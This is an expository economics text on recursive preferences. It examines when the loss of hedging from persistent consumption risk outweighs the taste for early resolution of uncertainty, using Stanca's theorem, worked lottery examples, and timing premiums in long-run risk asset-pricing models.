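The loss of hedging does not depend on a taste for information. It also occurs under multiplier preferences, which are indifferent to the timing of news at β = 1. With θ = 3, their absolute risk aversion is 1/3, the same as the logarithm's at a total of 3. Independent risks are worth 2.917 whether the news is early or gradual, and the persistent lottery is worth 2.836. The loss of hedging is therefore 0.081, almost as large as under the logarithm, but there is no gain from information to offset it.

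For small risks, the loss from removing hedging is approximately βA times the covariance of utility between the periods, with A evaluated at total utility. This loss depends on the size of A, whereas at β = 1 the gain from early news depends on how much A falls as utility rises.

Strzalecki found that, in two broad classes of ambiguity-aversion models, the dislike of correlation always outweighs the taste for early news. Under recursive preferences, which of the two is stronger depends on the shape of φ.

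### Would people gain by ignoring the news?

Confusing the two forces can make a dislike of persistence look like a preference for ignorance. D'Addona and Brevik (2011) argued in *Rational Ignorance in Long-Run Risk Models* that people with Epstein–Zin preferences would gain by committing to ignore news about economic growth. They found gains equivalent to raising lifetime consumption by more than 40 percent, even though the people in their model supposedly prefer early resolution.

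d'Addona (2018) gives the details in a later paper with the same title. Each month's consumption growth is the sum of a constant, a trend that changes slowly, and random noise. An informed person always knows the current trend. An ignorant person knows how the economy works and what they currently consume, but commits never to learn the trend. Both hold the same assets and consume the same amounts.

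With risk aversion of 10, d'Addona finds that ignorance is worth 43 percent of lifetime consumption at an EIS of 1.5, and 35 percent at an EIS of 1. A second set of parameters, with risk aversion of 2 and an EIS of 1, gives 12.6 percent. To gain, a person must commit to ignoring the trend permanently. Someone who expects to follow it in all later months loses by ignoring it for a single month, as we would expect of a person who prefers early resolution.

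Epstein and colleagues replied that the exercise does not measure the value of information, because D'Addona and Brevik give the ignorant person a different consumption process rather than less information about the same one. In this process, growth has no persistent trend and its variance is adjusted to match. The apparent gain from ignorance comes from removing autocorrelation, the correlation of growth with its own past values.

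With the parameters behind the 43 percent figure, growth over ten years has a standard deviation of about 13 percent under the original process for someone who does not know the current trend. If growth were independent from month to month with the same monthly variance, the standard deviation would be about 9 percent. Substituting independent growth therefore lowers the risk assigned to someone who refuses to look at the trend, even though refusing to look cannot make consumption ten years from now less uncertain.

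The lotteries with payoffs of 2 and 1 give a small example of the mistake. If the risks are independent throughout and only the news changes, knowing less lowers the value from 2.913 to 2.871. Replacing the persistent lottery with independent, gradual risks raises the value from 2.828 to 2.871, which could be mistaken for a reward for knowing less, but this replacement changes the risks as well as the news.

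Someone could arrive at d'Addona's number if they forgot each month's growth as soon as it happened, expected to keep forgetting, and valued the future one month at a time. They would treat each month's growth as independent of the last, even though the consumption they receive over a lifetime is as persistent as everyone else's. Recursive preferences rank temporal lotteries, and this person would be assigning the value of a lottery with independent growth to one with persistent growth.

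D'Addona does not answer the objection in his 2018 paper. He thanks Epstein for comments but does not cite the published reply, and he maintains that ignorance affects utility only through the timing of information. Yet his explanation is close to the critics' point. He writes that ignorance removes the correlation between current and expected future growth, and that the ignorant person "effectively finds herself living in an economy" where growth has no persistence.

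*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Brevik and D'Addona, 2013) reports a similar finding for an economy that switches randomly between booms and recessions. Extra information brings only moderate gains in that economy, while choosing to learn slowly might bring large ones. The gains from slow learning, too, would count as gains from ignorance only if they were calculated with the actual consumption process held fixed.

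Epstein and colleagues point to a 2007 paper by Hengjie Ai that takes another approach to the question. Ai asks how much consumption a person would give up to learn the persistent part of an economy's production process exactly, instead of receiving a noisy signal of it.

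## When does hedging outweigh early knowledge?

With φ = log and payoffs of 2 and 1, persistence harmed the person more through lost hedging than it helped through early news. Stanca asks which risk adjustments guarantee this result for all payoffs, odds and discount factors, and answers in Theorem 1 of the paper's March 2026 version.

The theorem concerns correlation aversion with the early news included. Suppose a lottery starts with independent risks that have the same odds in each period, and its persistence is then raised in steps. A correlation-averse person never likes the lottery better after a step than before it.

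The theorem assumes two risky periods and a φ that has three continuous derivatives and implies a preference for early information at every discount factor up to 1. Under these assumptions, every recursive preference built on φ is correlation averse if and only if φ is concave and satisfies IRRA. Multiplier preferences meet both conditions, as do Epstein–Zin preferences with a concave φ. Only a linear φ makes a person indifferent to persistence in every case.

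### Independence against full persistence

The two extremes are independent tosses and a single toss that settles both periods. Let e be the certainty equivalent of one period's toss alone, in utility units. If the tosses are independent, the person faces the first toss with a sure βe added to both outcomes. Under DARA, adding a sure amount never raises the risk premium, so independent tosses are worth at least e + βe. If one toss settles both periods, it multiplies both outcomes by 1 + β. Under IRRA, scaling up a lottery never lowers the risk premium as a share of the mean, so this persistent lottery is worth at most (1 + β)e. The two bounds are equal, so independent tosses are at least as good as the single toss.

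The standard models reach this result in different ways. With φ = log, relative risk aversion is constant, so the persistent lottery is worth exactly (1 + β)e. Independent risks are worth more. With multiplier preferences, absolute risk aversion is constant, so independent risks are worth exactly (1 + β)e. The persistent lottery is worth less.

The argument works for any number of periods and consumption levels, so it determines the choice between gambles A and B for anyone whose φ satisfies DARA and IRRA. With ten tosses, β = 1, u(c) = c and multiplier preferences with θ = 4, gamble B is worth 4.69 and gamble A is worth 2.46, although both have an expected total of 5. Stanca uses the same argument in the paper's supplement to compare independent draws that go on forever with a single draw that repeats forever.

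### Every degree of persistence in between

The proof of the theorem treats value as a function of persistence and examines its slope. This rules out a case that comparing the extremes cannot, in which value falls at first and then partly recovers, so that the person would welcome some increases in persistence.

Suppose consumption in each of two periods is equally likely to be high, with utility a, or low, with utility b. Let r be the correlation between the periods, so that consumption stays the same with probability (1 + r)/2. Let m be the average of φ(a) and φ(b), and let δ = (φ(a) − φ(b))/2. The expected value of φ in the second period is then m + rδ if consumption was high in the first period and m − rδ if it was low.

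The earlier function W gives the value of reaching a period, put through φ. Here it needs a second argument for the utility consumed in that period, so W(d, y) = φ(y + βφ⁻¹(d)). Before the first toss, the person averages

F(r) = ½W(m + rδ, a) + ½W(m − rδ, b).

The lottery's value is φ⁻¹(F), which rises and falls with F. The proof looks at F in three places.

**At independence.** When r = 0, the second period has the same certainty equivalent e after either outcome. The slope of F is

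F′(0) = ½βδ[φ′(a + βe) − φ′(b + βe)]/φ′(e).

Since a is larger than b and a concave φ flattens as it rises, the bracket cannot be positive.

A preference for early news makes W convex in d, as Kreps and Porteus found. F averages two such functions, so it is convex in persistence, r, meaning that its slope never falls as r rises.

**At full persistence.** When r = 1, each outcome is certain to repeat, so the certainty equivalents of the second period are a and b themselves. The slope is

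F′(1) = ½βδ[φ′((1 + β)a)/φ′(a) − φ′((1 + β)b)/φ′(b)].

The sign of the bracket depends on how the ratio φ′((1 + β)z)/φ′(z) changes with z. The derivative of its logarithm is [R(z) − R((1 + β)z)]/z, which is zero or negative under IRRA. The ratio is therefore no larger at a than at b, so F′(1) ≤ 0. Because F′ never falls as r rises to 1, it is also zero or negative at every r below 1.

The table shows three risk adjustments at increasing levels of persistence, with payoffs of 2 and 1, u(c) = c and β = 1. The third adjustment violates IRRA.

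| Correlation r | φ = log x | φ = −exp(−x/3) | φ = log(x − 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.871 | 2.917 | 2.662 |
| 0.2 | 2.856 | 2.901 | 2.647 |
| 0.5 | 2.839 | 2.876 | 2.654 |
| 0.8 | 2.830 | 2.852 | 2.697 |
| 1 | 2.828 | 2.836 | 2.747 |

Under the logarithm, the first 0.2 of correlation causes a loss of 0.015, and the last 0.2 causes a loss of only 0.002. The slope at full persistence is zero. This is true of all Epstein–Zin preferences because their relative risk aversion is constant, and these preferences only just satisfy the theorem's condition.

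All three columns fall at first, as they would for any strictly concave φ. Near independence, the loss of hedging is proportional to r, while the gain from early news is proportional only to r². The loss is therefore larger when r is small enough, however much the person likes early news.

The theorem's conditions are also necessary. If φ curves upwards somewhere, we can choose payoffs for which F′(0) is positive, so the person welcomes the first increase in persistence. If R falls over some range, Stanca chooses payoffs in that range and a β small enough that (1 + β)z also stays in it. F′(1) is then positive, so the person welcomes the last increase.

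### A risk-averse person who prefers persistence

The last column of the table uses φ(x) = log(x − 0.9) and shows how severe the failure can be. This function is concave, so the person dislikes risk and wants to hedge. Absolute risk aversion, 1/(x − 0.9), falls as x rises, and so does relative risk aversion, x/(x − 0.9), which is 10 at x = 1, 1.8 at x = 2 and 1.3 at x = 4. As r rises, the value in this column falls until r is about 0.3 and then climbs. Once r passes about 0.58, the person prefers the persistent lottery to independent risks.

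We can separate the two forces, as before, with a lottery whose periods are independent but whose outcomes are both known at the first date. This person values it at 2.869. Early news therefore adds 0.207 to the value of independent risks, and losing the hedge subtracts 0.123. Under the logarithm, early news added 0.042 and losing the hedge subtracted 0.085.

Early news is worth so much because the person strongly dislikes facing the last toss on its own. The toss leaves them at either 2 or 1, and its certainty equivalent is only 1.23 because φ falls to minus infinity at 0.9. If they learn the outcome one period sooner, they face the toss together with another period's consumption, which keeps them well above 0.9.

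This φ can imply a preference for information at every discount factor while violating IRRA because it is defined only for utility above 0.9. For this function, the test for early resolution reduces to y ≥ 0.9(1 − β), where y is the utility consumed in between. The test always holds because y must be above 0.9. With utility restricted to this range, the example therefore satisfies every assumption of the theorem except IRRA.

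A milder violation reverses less of the ranking. With φ(x) = log(x − k) and the same payoffs, full persistence beats independence only if k is greater than 2/3. At k = 0.5, independent risks are worth 2.813, a correlation of 0.8 lowers the value to 2.783, and full persistence raises it to 2.791. This person prefers independence to full persistence but is not correlation averse, because they prefer full persistence to a correlation of 0.8.

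### When the taste for information is enough

If utility can be any positive number, a φ that favours information at every discount factor β is also concave and satisfies IRRA. By the theorem, anyone with such a φ is therefore correlation averse. IRRA has to be assumed separately only when utility has a positive lower bound, as in the example with 0.9.

Stanca stated the result in almost this form in the abstract of a January 2022 talk, which said that an increase in correlation makes a decision-maker who prefers early resolution worse off. That claim is too broad when β is fixed at one value. For example, a person with A(x) = 1/x² and β = 1 always prefers early news, but also welcomes the last increase in persistence whatever the payoffs, because φ′(2z)/φ′(z) = exp(−1/(2z)) rises with z.

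The theorem's condition, IRRA, can be stronger than necessary for one person's β. At a given β, the proof compares R only at z and (1 + β)z. If β is close to 1, R may dip briefly between those levels, as long as it is no lower at about twice any level of utility than at that level. The theorem covers every β, including values low enough for a short dip to matter, so IRRA rules out every dip.

A risk-averse person who prefers late resolution faces no trade-off, because persistence both removes their hedge and gives them news earlier than they want it. In the proof, W is now concave, so the slope of F starts at or below zero and never rises. This argument does not use IRRA. For example, φ(x) = x − x²/20 is increasing and concave for x below 10, and its absolute risk aversion rises with x. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and β = 1, independent risks with gradual news are worth 2.968. Early news lowers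 this to 2.964, and full persistence lowers it to 2.929.

Epstein–Zin preferences cannot describe such a person, because in that model everyone who wants to hedge also wants early news.

### More than two levels of consumption

Stanca states the theorem for any number of consumption levels. The proof above works for two levels with any probabilities, but the theorem needs a restriction when there are three. Suppose consumption in each of two periods is 1, 2 or 8 with equal probability, and let φ = log, u(c) = c and β = 1. This φ meets all the theorem's conditions.

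The lottery is worth 5.511 when the risks are independent. A step of 1/9 between levels 1 and 8 ensures that neither level ever follows the other, and the value falls to 5.107. After a further step of 1/9 between levels 1 and 2, a 1 is always followed by another 1, and a 2 is never followed by a 1. This makes the lottery more persistent, but its value rises to 5.129. A final step of 1/9 between levels 2 and 8 makes every outcome repeat, and the value falls to 5.040.

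This happens because IRRA no longer guarantees a negative slope at the end of a step. With two levels, a completed step makes each outcome certain to repeat, so IRRA determines the sign. In this example, after the step between 1 and 2, a first-period 2 may still be followed by an 8, so the future after a 2 is better than another 2.

The paper's proof joins the curves for successive steps end to end and uses the slope at the end of the last curve to infer the slope everywhere. This is valid only if the slope never falls. Here the slope is positive at the end of the step between 1 and 2 but negative at the start of the step between 2 and 8.

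The person in this example still prefers independence to each of the persistent lotteries. The direct argument from DARA and IRRA also shows that independence is at least as good as full persistence for any number of levels. But the ranking of one persistent lottery against another can fail when the steps involve different pairs of levels, just as the ranking by informativeness could.

### An infinite horizon

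It is less clear what "more persistent" should mean over an infinite horizon, where a first outcome may be followed by a tree of later possibilities. In the supplement, Stanca reduces each tree to its present equivalent, the amount of consumption that the person would like just as much as the tree if they consumed nothing afterwards. One lottery is then more persistent than another if steps of the same kind strengthen the link between next period's consumption and the present equivalent of what follows.

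With this definition, he extends the theorem to preferences with u(c) = c^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. For a concave φ that favours information at every β, IRRA is again equivalent to correlation aversion. The proof follows the same steps as in the two-period case, so it has the same difficulty with more than two levels.

A drawback of the definition is that two people may disagree about which of two lotteries is more persistent, because the present equivalent depends on each person's preferences. In the two-period case, the order depends only on the probabilities.

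### Is rising relative risk aversion plausible?

Suppose a coin toss decides a person's consumption for one week, and the person would give up 5 percent of that week's value to avoid the risk. Under increasing relative risk aversion (IRRA), the person would give up at least 5 percent of four weeks' value if the same toss decided consumption for all four. IRRA also limits how quickly absolute risk aversion can fall, and therefore how strong the taste for early news can be.

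Stanca gives two reasons to accept it. Kenneth Arrow treated increasing relative risk aversion as an important class of utility functions in his essays on risk, published in 1971. Peter Wakker's 2010 textbook *Prospect Theory* reports that empirical findings support both DARA and IRRA.

Those findings concern gambles over money, while φ applies to utility. How well they carry over depends on u. If a person consumes the prize at once and u(c) = c^ρ/ρ, their relative risk aversion over consumption is

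1 − ρ + ρR(u(c)).

When the EIS is above 1, relative risk aversion over consumption rises with the prize exactly when R rises with utility, so evidence about the first applies to the second. When the EIS is exactly 1, u is the logarithm and relative risk aversion over consumption is 1 + A(log c). This can rise only if A rises, which contradicts DARA. Evidence that people are more averse to proportional gambles at higher stakes would therefore support the theorem's conditions at an EIS above 1, but would count against the preference for early news at an EIS of exactly 1.

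Experiments on correlation itself give less direct support. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found that subjects were correlation averse on average, for both positively and negatively correlated lotteries. IRRA predicts this, but a person with φ(x) = log(x − 0.5), which violates IRRA, would also choose independent risks over fully persistent ones at payoffs of 2 and 1. To detect such a violation, an experiment would have to compare strong persistence with full persistence, and their values differ by less than 0.01 in this example.

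The most natural argument against IRRA is that someone who needs a minimum to live on may fear even small proportional risks when poor and tolerate them when rich. The function log(x − 0.9) resembles this preference, but its x is the utility of the whole remaining future. The 0.9 stays the same whether one period remains or a hundred, while the total amount a person needs to live on grows with the number of periods.

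A minimum for each period belongs in u rather than φ. With u(c) = c − 0.9 and φ = log, relative risk aversion over consumption still falls as consumption rises, but R is constant and IRRA holds. At payoffs of 2 and 1 and β = 1, this person values independent risks at 0.786 units of utility and the persistent lottery at 0.663. Moving the minimum from φ to u therefore reverses the preference for persistence. Subsistence would count against IRRA only if people needed a fixed minimum for their whole remaining future, regardless of its length.

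## How far does the taste for information limit what one would pay for less persistent risk?

Early news is worth more when absolute risk aversion A falls quickly as utility rises. Increasing relative risk aversion (IRRA) limits how fast A can fall, and therefore how much early news can offset the harm from persistence.

### A ceiling on the taste for early news

Relative risk aversion is R(x) = xA(x), so its slope is A(x) + xA′(x). IRRA means that this slope is never negative, and DARA means that A′(x) is never positive. Together they give

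−A(x)/x ≤ A′(x) ≤ 0.

In other words, when utility rises by 1 percent, absolute risk aversion falls by at most about 1 percent.

Stanca uses this to derive an approximate upper bound on ER, which measures the local strength of the taste for early news. When β is close to 1, ER(x, y) is close to A(x) − A(x + y), the fall in absolute risk aversion as utility rises by y. For small y, that fall is about −A′(x)y, which is at most A(x)y/x.

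This ceiling is useful for long horizons, where one period's consumption y is small compared with the value x of everything that follows. It does not help with two periods of similar size. If y is at least as large as x, the ceiling is at least A(x), which ER already cannot exceed when φ is concave.

We can derive an exact ceiling directly from the definitions. Suppose that βx + y is at least x. IRRA then gives R(βx + y) ≥ R(x), and dividing by βx + y gives

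A(βx + y) ≥ xA(x)/(βx + y).

Substituting this into ER(x, y) = A(x) − βA(βx + y) gives

ER(x, y) ≤ A(x) × y/(βx + y).

DARA supplies a floor in the same way. Since A(βx + y) is at most A(x), ER is at least (1 − β)A(x).

The two standard models lie at opposite ends of this range. Epstein–Zin preferences have constant relative risk aversion, so they reach the ceiling. Multiplier preferences have constant absolute risk aversion, so they reach the floor, which is close to zero when β is close to 1. The Epstein–Zin form therefore implies the strongest taste for early news among risk adjustments that satisfy DARA and IRRA and have the same A(x).

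If βx + y is less than x, both inequalities reverse, and so does the order of the two models. The reversal occurs at y = (1 − β)x, which is the case of steady consumption over an infinite horizon. The lower and upper bounds are equal there, so ER equals (1 − β)A(x) whatever the shape of φ.

The ceiling is a share of A(x), so it rises with risk aversion. Early news can remove at most y/(βx + y) of the cost of a small risk, but someone who is ten times as risk averse may still have ten times the taste for early news.

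### Early news makes up for at most half of the lost hedging

The ceiling also tells us how much persistence must hurt when risks are small. Suppose consumption utility in each of two periods has mean μ and a small variance s², and the periods are independent. Learning the second outcome at the first date is worth about ½βs² × ER(μ, μ). Making the periods perfectly correlated then costs about βs² × A((1 + β)μ) in lost hedging. Early news therefore makes up for this fraction of the loss:

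ER(μ, μ) / [2A((1 + β)μ)].

The exact ceiling on ER(μ, μ) is A(μ)/(1 + β). IRRA also implies that A(μ) is at most (1 + β)A((1 + β)μ), so the fraction is at most one half. Under DARA, the fraction is at least (1 − β)/2.

The table shows four risk adjustments at μ = 1.5 and β = 1. The second column gives the share of a small risk's cost that early news removes, and the third gives the share of the lost hedging that early news makes up for.

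| Risk adjustment φ | Cost of risk removed | Lost hedging made up for |
|---|---|---|
| log(x − 0.9), violates IRRA | 71% | 125% |
| log x, Epstein–Zin | 50% | 50% |
| log(x + 1.5) | 33% | 25% |
| −exp(−x/3), multiplier | 0% | 0% |

Early news would make up for all of the lost hedging at β = 1 only if absolute risk aversion fell by two thirds when utility doubled. Under IRRA, it can fall by at most half. With φ(x) = log(x − 0.5), it falls by 60 percent between 1.5 and 3, which is why the agent still prefers independent risks to fully persistent ones in the earlier example.

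### What someone would pay to remove persistence

The persistence premium is the share of consumption a person would give up to remove persistence. Stanca defines it for two risky periods, each equally likely to bring high consumption a or low consumption b, where r is again the correlation between them. The premium π(r) is the percentage cut in all the independent lottery's payoffs that makes it only as good as the lottery with correlation r. Consumption in the opening period is not cut.

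The premium measures the net effect of persistence. A person who pays it regains the hedge but also waits longer for news about the second period. Someone who likes early news will therefore pay less than the hedge alone is worth to them.

With φ = log and u(c) = c, cutting every payoff by some percentage cuts the value by the same percentage, so the premium is 1 − V(r)/V(0). At payoffs of 2 and 1 and β = 1, independent risks are worth 2.871 and fully persistent ones 2.828, so the premium is 1.5 percent.

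| Correlation r | φ = log x | φ = −exp(−x/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

### An approximation with three terms

Stanca's Corollary 1 approximates the premium near full persistence, in the spirit of the Arrow–Pratt formula for the price of a small risk and of Bommier's work on correlation. It uses the function F(r) from the proof of the theorem, which is the lottery's value put through φ, and δ, which is half the difference between φ(a) and φ(b). Expanding F around r = 1 to second order gives

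π(r) ≈ K × [G − S(1 − r) − C(1 − r)²],

where K is a positive constant that converts changes in F into a share of consumption. With u(c) = c, the other three coefficients are

G = F(0) − F(1),

S = ½βδ × ∫ from b to a of [φ′((1 + β)z)/φ′(z)] × [R((1 + β)z) − R(z)]/z dz,

C = ¼βδ² × [φ′((1 + β)a)ER(a, a)/φ′(a)² + φ′((1 + β)b)ER(b, b)/φ′(b)²].

The coefficient C differs from the one in Stanca's paper because the printed expansion omits the factor of one half in the second-order Taylor term. It also has β² where the derivative gives β, and φ′(a) and φ′(b) where the derivative gives their squares. We can check the correction with φ = log, payoffs of 2 and 1, and β = 1. The printed coefficient is then 0.023 and the corrected one is 0.015. The premium must be zero at r = 0, and only the corrected coefficient brings the approximation close to zero.

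The gap G compares independent risks with fully persistent ones. At full persistence, the other two terms are zero, so the premium is approximately KG.

The slope S measures how quickly the premium falls as persistence drops just below its maximum. It depends on how much relative risk aversion rises between z and (1 + β)z, because a fully persistent lottery multiplies each payoff by 1 + β. The slope is zero for Epstein–Zin preferences, whose relative risk aversion is constant, and positive for multiplier preferences.

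The curvature C depends on ER at the two consumption levels. A stronger taste for early news bends the curve more, so the premium grows more slowly as persistence approaches its maximum.

The two standard models each use only one of the last two terms when β = 1. With the logarithm, the slope is zero and the approximation is

π(r) ≈ 0.0149 − 0.0150(1 − r)².

With multiplier preferences and θ = 3, the curvature is zero and G equals S, so the approximation reduces to π(r) ≈ 0.029r. Both formulas match the exact premiums in the table to within about 0.05 percentage points.

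### Limits of the approximation

G is the value of the hedging lost under full persistence minus the value of the information gained, so the first two terms cannot be read as the value of hedging and the third as the value of information.

The logarithm and the multiplier form give almost the same hedging losses, but the premium for removing full persistence is 1.5 percent under the logarithm and 2.8 percent under the multiplier form. Most of the difference arises because early news is valuable only to the person with φ = log. This taste for information roughly halves the premium through the first term, since the curvature term is zero at full persistence.

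The approximation can also fail slightly below full persistence. With the same payoffs and φ(x) = −x⁻⁹/9, which has a constant relative risk aversion of 10, the exact premium is 3.6 percent at full persistence, 3.4 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.2 percent at 0.5. The approximation gives 4.3, 1.5 and −64 percent in the same three cases.

A quadratic fitted at the point of certainty fails here because this person's valuation of the second period changes too sharply near that point. After a first-period 2, full persistence guarantees another 2. At a correlation of 0.9, there is a 5 percent chance of a 1 instead, and the certainty equivalent of the second period drops from 2 to 1.39. Corollary 1 is therefore useful for identifying which features of φ matter near full persistence, but inaccurate for calculating premiums when risk aversion is high and the payoffs are far apart.

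For small risks, there is a simpler formula. Subtracting the information gain from the hedging loss gives a premium for removing full persistence. For Epstein–Zin preferences with u(c) = c and β = 1, it is approximately

R × (s/μ)²/8.

Here s/μ is the standard deviation of one period's consumption as a share of its mean. With the same hedging loss but no information gain, the premium would be twice as large. At payoffs of 1.6 and 1.4, the formula gives a premium of 0.056 percent when R = 1 and 0.56 percent when R = 10. The exact premiums are 0.056 and 0.50 percent.

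### One parameter drives both forces

The next table separates the two forces for payoffs of 2 and 1 under Epstein–Zin preferences with different values of R. As before, β = 1 and u(c) = c. The information gain is the value of learning both independent outcomes at the first date. The hedging loss is the value lost by then making them perfectly correlated.

| Relative risk aversion R | Information gain | Hedging loss | Persistence premium |
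|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.085 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.157 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.232 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.077 | 1.8% |

When R rises from 1 to 10, the information gain and the hedging loss both roughly double. In every row, early news offsets about half of the lost hedging. This is because, in the small-risk formulas with Epstein–Zin preferences, both effects are proportional to R, so R cancels from their ratio. The discount factor β also cancels, leaving a ratio of one half.

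A modeller who raises R to make people dislike persistence more therefore also gives them a stronger taste for early news, at least while risks are small. Lowering R to weaken that taste reduces the dislike of persistence in the same proportion.

At the payoffs in the table, the premium rises with risk aversion only up to an R of about 5, whereas Stanca writes that, in the standard models, the gap between independent and fully persistent lotteries grows with the risk-aversion parameter. An extremely risk-averse person values any lottery at close to its worst outcome, which here is consumption of 1 in both periods. That outcome has a probability of 1/4 under independence and 1/2 under full persistence, but the difference matters less as R grows. At R = 20, independent risks are worth 2.11 and persistent ones 2.07, both close to the minimum of 2.

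In applied work, R is not usually a parameter that economists choose directly. They choose the EIS and risk aversion over wealth, and when the EIS is above 1 these give

R = (risk aversion over wealth − 1/EIS) / (1 − 1/EIS).

The numerator is the gap that Bommier related to the taste for hedging, and its sign also determines whether the person wants early news. Once the EIS is fixed, only risk aversion over wealth can be adjusted to fit attitudes to risk, persistence and timing together.

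Kubler and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem. When people may face any kind of choice, the standard dynamic models cannot combine consistent plans, attitudes to risk that are separate from attitudes to time, and the possibility of indifference to when uncertainty is resolved.

With multiplier preferences, a stronger dislike of persistence does not create a taste for early news when β = 1. With θ = 0.3, relative risk aversion is 10 at a total utility of 3, the mean total in these lotteries. A person with these preferences would pay 9.0 percent of consumption to remove full persistence, compared with 3.6 percent under Epstein–Zin preferences with R = 10. But multiplier preferences are at the floor for every θ and Epstein–Zin preferences are at the ceiling for every R, and neither model has a parameter that moves a person between the two.

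## How large are these premiums in models of markets and taxes?

In the two-period lotteries with payoffs of 2 and 1, people with Epstein–Zin preferences would give up at most about 5 percent of consumption to remove persistence. When economists fit the same preferences to financial data, the results imply that people would give up 20 to 40 percent for either early news or less persistent growth.

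### A slow trend in consumption growth

Between 1929 and 1998, American shares earned about 6.3 percent a year more than safe assets. This gap is called the equity premium. It is hard to explain because total consumption is quite steady: the standard deviation of its annual growth was only 2.9 percent. Bansal and Yaron (2004), in *Risks for the Long Run*, proposed that investors fear slow changes in the economy's growth prospects. In the simpler version of their model, monthly consumption growth follows

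log(cₜ₊₁/cₜ) = m + gₜ + σεₜ₊₁,

gₜ₊₁ = κgₜ + λσηₜ₊₁.

As in d'Addona's model, growth is the sum of a constant m, a trend g and random noise. The trend fades by a small fraction each month and has its own shocks. The shocks ε and η are independent and each have a variance of 1. Bansal and Yaron set σ at 0.78 percent, κ at 0.979 and λ at 0.044.

The trend accounts for only 4.4 percent of the monthly variation in growth, so statisticians can hardly distinguish this process from independent growth in samples of realistic length. But a shock to the trend takes almost three years to fade by half, and its effects on consumption accumulate. A typical trend shock raises the next month's growth by 0.03 percentage points and eventually raises the level of consumption by 1.6 percent, about twice as much as a typical noise shock does.

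Bad news about the trend lowers share prices at once, because investors expect lower dividends for years. It also lowers interest rates, which supports share prices, but at an EIS of 1.5 this offsets only about a fifth of the effect of lower dividends. Shares therefore lose value just when the investor's future gets worse. In the standard model, investors ask for no compensation for this risk, since current consumption has not changed. With Epstein–Zin preferences, the compensation for trend risk is proportional to risk aversion minus 1/EIS.

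The table shows the equity premium in percent per year at an EIS of 1.5. Changing volatility means the size of the shocks also drifts slowly.

| Consumption growth | Risk aversion 7.5 | Risk aversion 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Slow trend | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Slow trend and changing volatility | 4.0 | 6.8 |

The premium is negative in the first row because dividends there are unrelated to consumption. When the correlation between the two is 0.25, the premium is still only 0.1 percent.

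Stanca attributes the higher premium to a dislike of persistence that outweighs the taste for early news. The equity premium alone cannot confirm this, because the gap between risk aversion and 1/EIS determines how strong both tastes are.

### The price of hearing everything next month

Epstein and colleagues asked what share of consumption, now and at every later date, this investor would give up to learn next month what all future consumption will be. The table shows their answers.

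| Consumption growth | EIS | Risk aversion 7.5 | Risk aversion 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend | 1 | 20% | 27% |
| Slow trend | 1.5 | 23% | 29% |
| Slow trend and changing volatility | 1.5 | 24% | 31% |
| Independent | 1.5 | 6.8% | 9.5% |

When the EIS is exactly 1 and volatility is constant, the timing premium has an exact formula. Each month brings news about the discounted average of log consumption at all future dates. The variance of that news is

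v = σ²[1 + (βλ/(1 − βκ))²].

The 1 in the bracket comes from the noise and the other term from the trend. With β = 0.998, the trend term is 3.66, so the trend produces almost four fifths of the variance of the news.

Utility here is measured in units of consumption, so cutting consumption by some percentage at every date cuts utility by the same percentage. Risk aversion over wealth is 1 − α, as before. If the news arrives month by month, risk lowers the logarithm of utility by (−α/2)vβ/(1 − β). If all of it arrives next month, the reduction is only (−α/2)vβ/(1 − β²). The difference between the two gives

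timing premium = 1 − exp[(α/2)vβ²/(1 − β²)].

At a risk aversion of 7.5, the two reductions are 0.460 and 0.230, and the premium is 20.5 percent.

Early resolution removes just under half of the cost of risk, a share of β/(1 + β). This share does not depend on the investor's risk aversion or on how persistent growth is. As before, hearing a piece of news n months sooner removes a share 1 − βⁿ of its cost. Averaging this share over all future months, with weights that shrink by a factor of β each month, gives β/(1 + β). The timing premium is therefore large in this model because the cost of risk is large.

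Epstein and colleagues found similar timing premiums in two models in which consumption occasionally collapses. In Robert Barro's 2009 model, a disaster has a 1.7 percent chance of striking each year and destroys 29 percent of consumption on average. With a risk aversion of 4 and an EIS of 2, the timing premium is 18 percent. In Jessica Wachter's 2013 model, the chance of a disaster drifts slowly around an average of about 3.5 percent. With a risk aversion of 3 and an EIS of 1, the timing premium is 42 percent, but it falls to 22 percent if that chance is constant.

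### Would anyone pay that much?

Epstein and colleagues see no reason to give up a quarter of one's consumption "just to know earlier, when I can't even use that information". They argue that economists should use introspection to judge how much people value early knowledge, as they already do for risk aversion, where many follow Mehra and Prescott (1985) in rejecting values above 10.

They accept that these judgements are subjective and do not expect a consensus. But they think the question is easier to answer if people cannot use the information. Otherwise, people would also have to judge how well they could change their plans, and what they could buy or sell to do so.

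The length of the horizon is a harder problem for anyone judging these premiums by introspection. Ai, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty*, recalculated the premiums, got almost the same results, and then examined how the gain grows as the news reaches further ahead. At a risk aversion of 10, learning the next 20 years of consumption is worth about 5 percent of lifetime consumption. Learning the next 50 years is worth only about half as much as learning all future consumption.

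About half of the timing premium comes from news about consumption more than fifty years away. Epstein and colleagues justify the infinite horizon as a reflection of the wish to leave bequests or as an approximation to a long life. Someone who answers the question by thinking about their own remaining decades is valuing much less news than the model includes. For that person, the model's premium may be closer to 5 percent than to 30, which is much less obviously absurd.

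The total premium for removing risk also seems too high in these models. Epstein and colleagues calculate that the investor would give up between 38 and 57 percent of consumption to replace the risky path with its expected value. Anyone who rejects the timing premium should probably reject these figures too, along with the combination of high risk aversion and a persistent trend.

They also attribute between two thirds and three quarters of that cost to late resolution, which is too much. Their ratio measures the share of utility that is left when the investor bears all the risk but learns the outcome early. If the investor did not care about timing, the ratio would still be around one half. Comparing the logarithms of the two losses instead gives late resolution a share of 40 to 48 percent.

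The timing premium is small when the EIS is close to 1 divided by risk aversion. With independent growth, a risk aversion of 10 and an EIS of 0.1, it is zero. But a low EIS worsens the model's fit to financial data. In Bansal and Yaron's model with constant volatility, lowering the EIS from 1.5 to 0.5 at a risk aversion of 10 reduces the equity premium from 4.2 to 1.2 percent. It also raises the safe interest rate from 1.3 to 4.9 percent, compared with an actual average of 0.9 percent.

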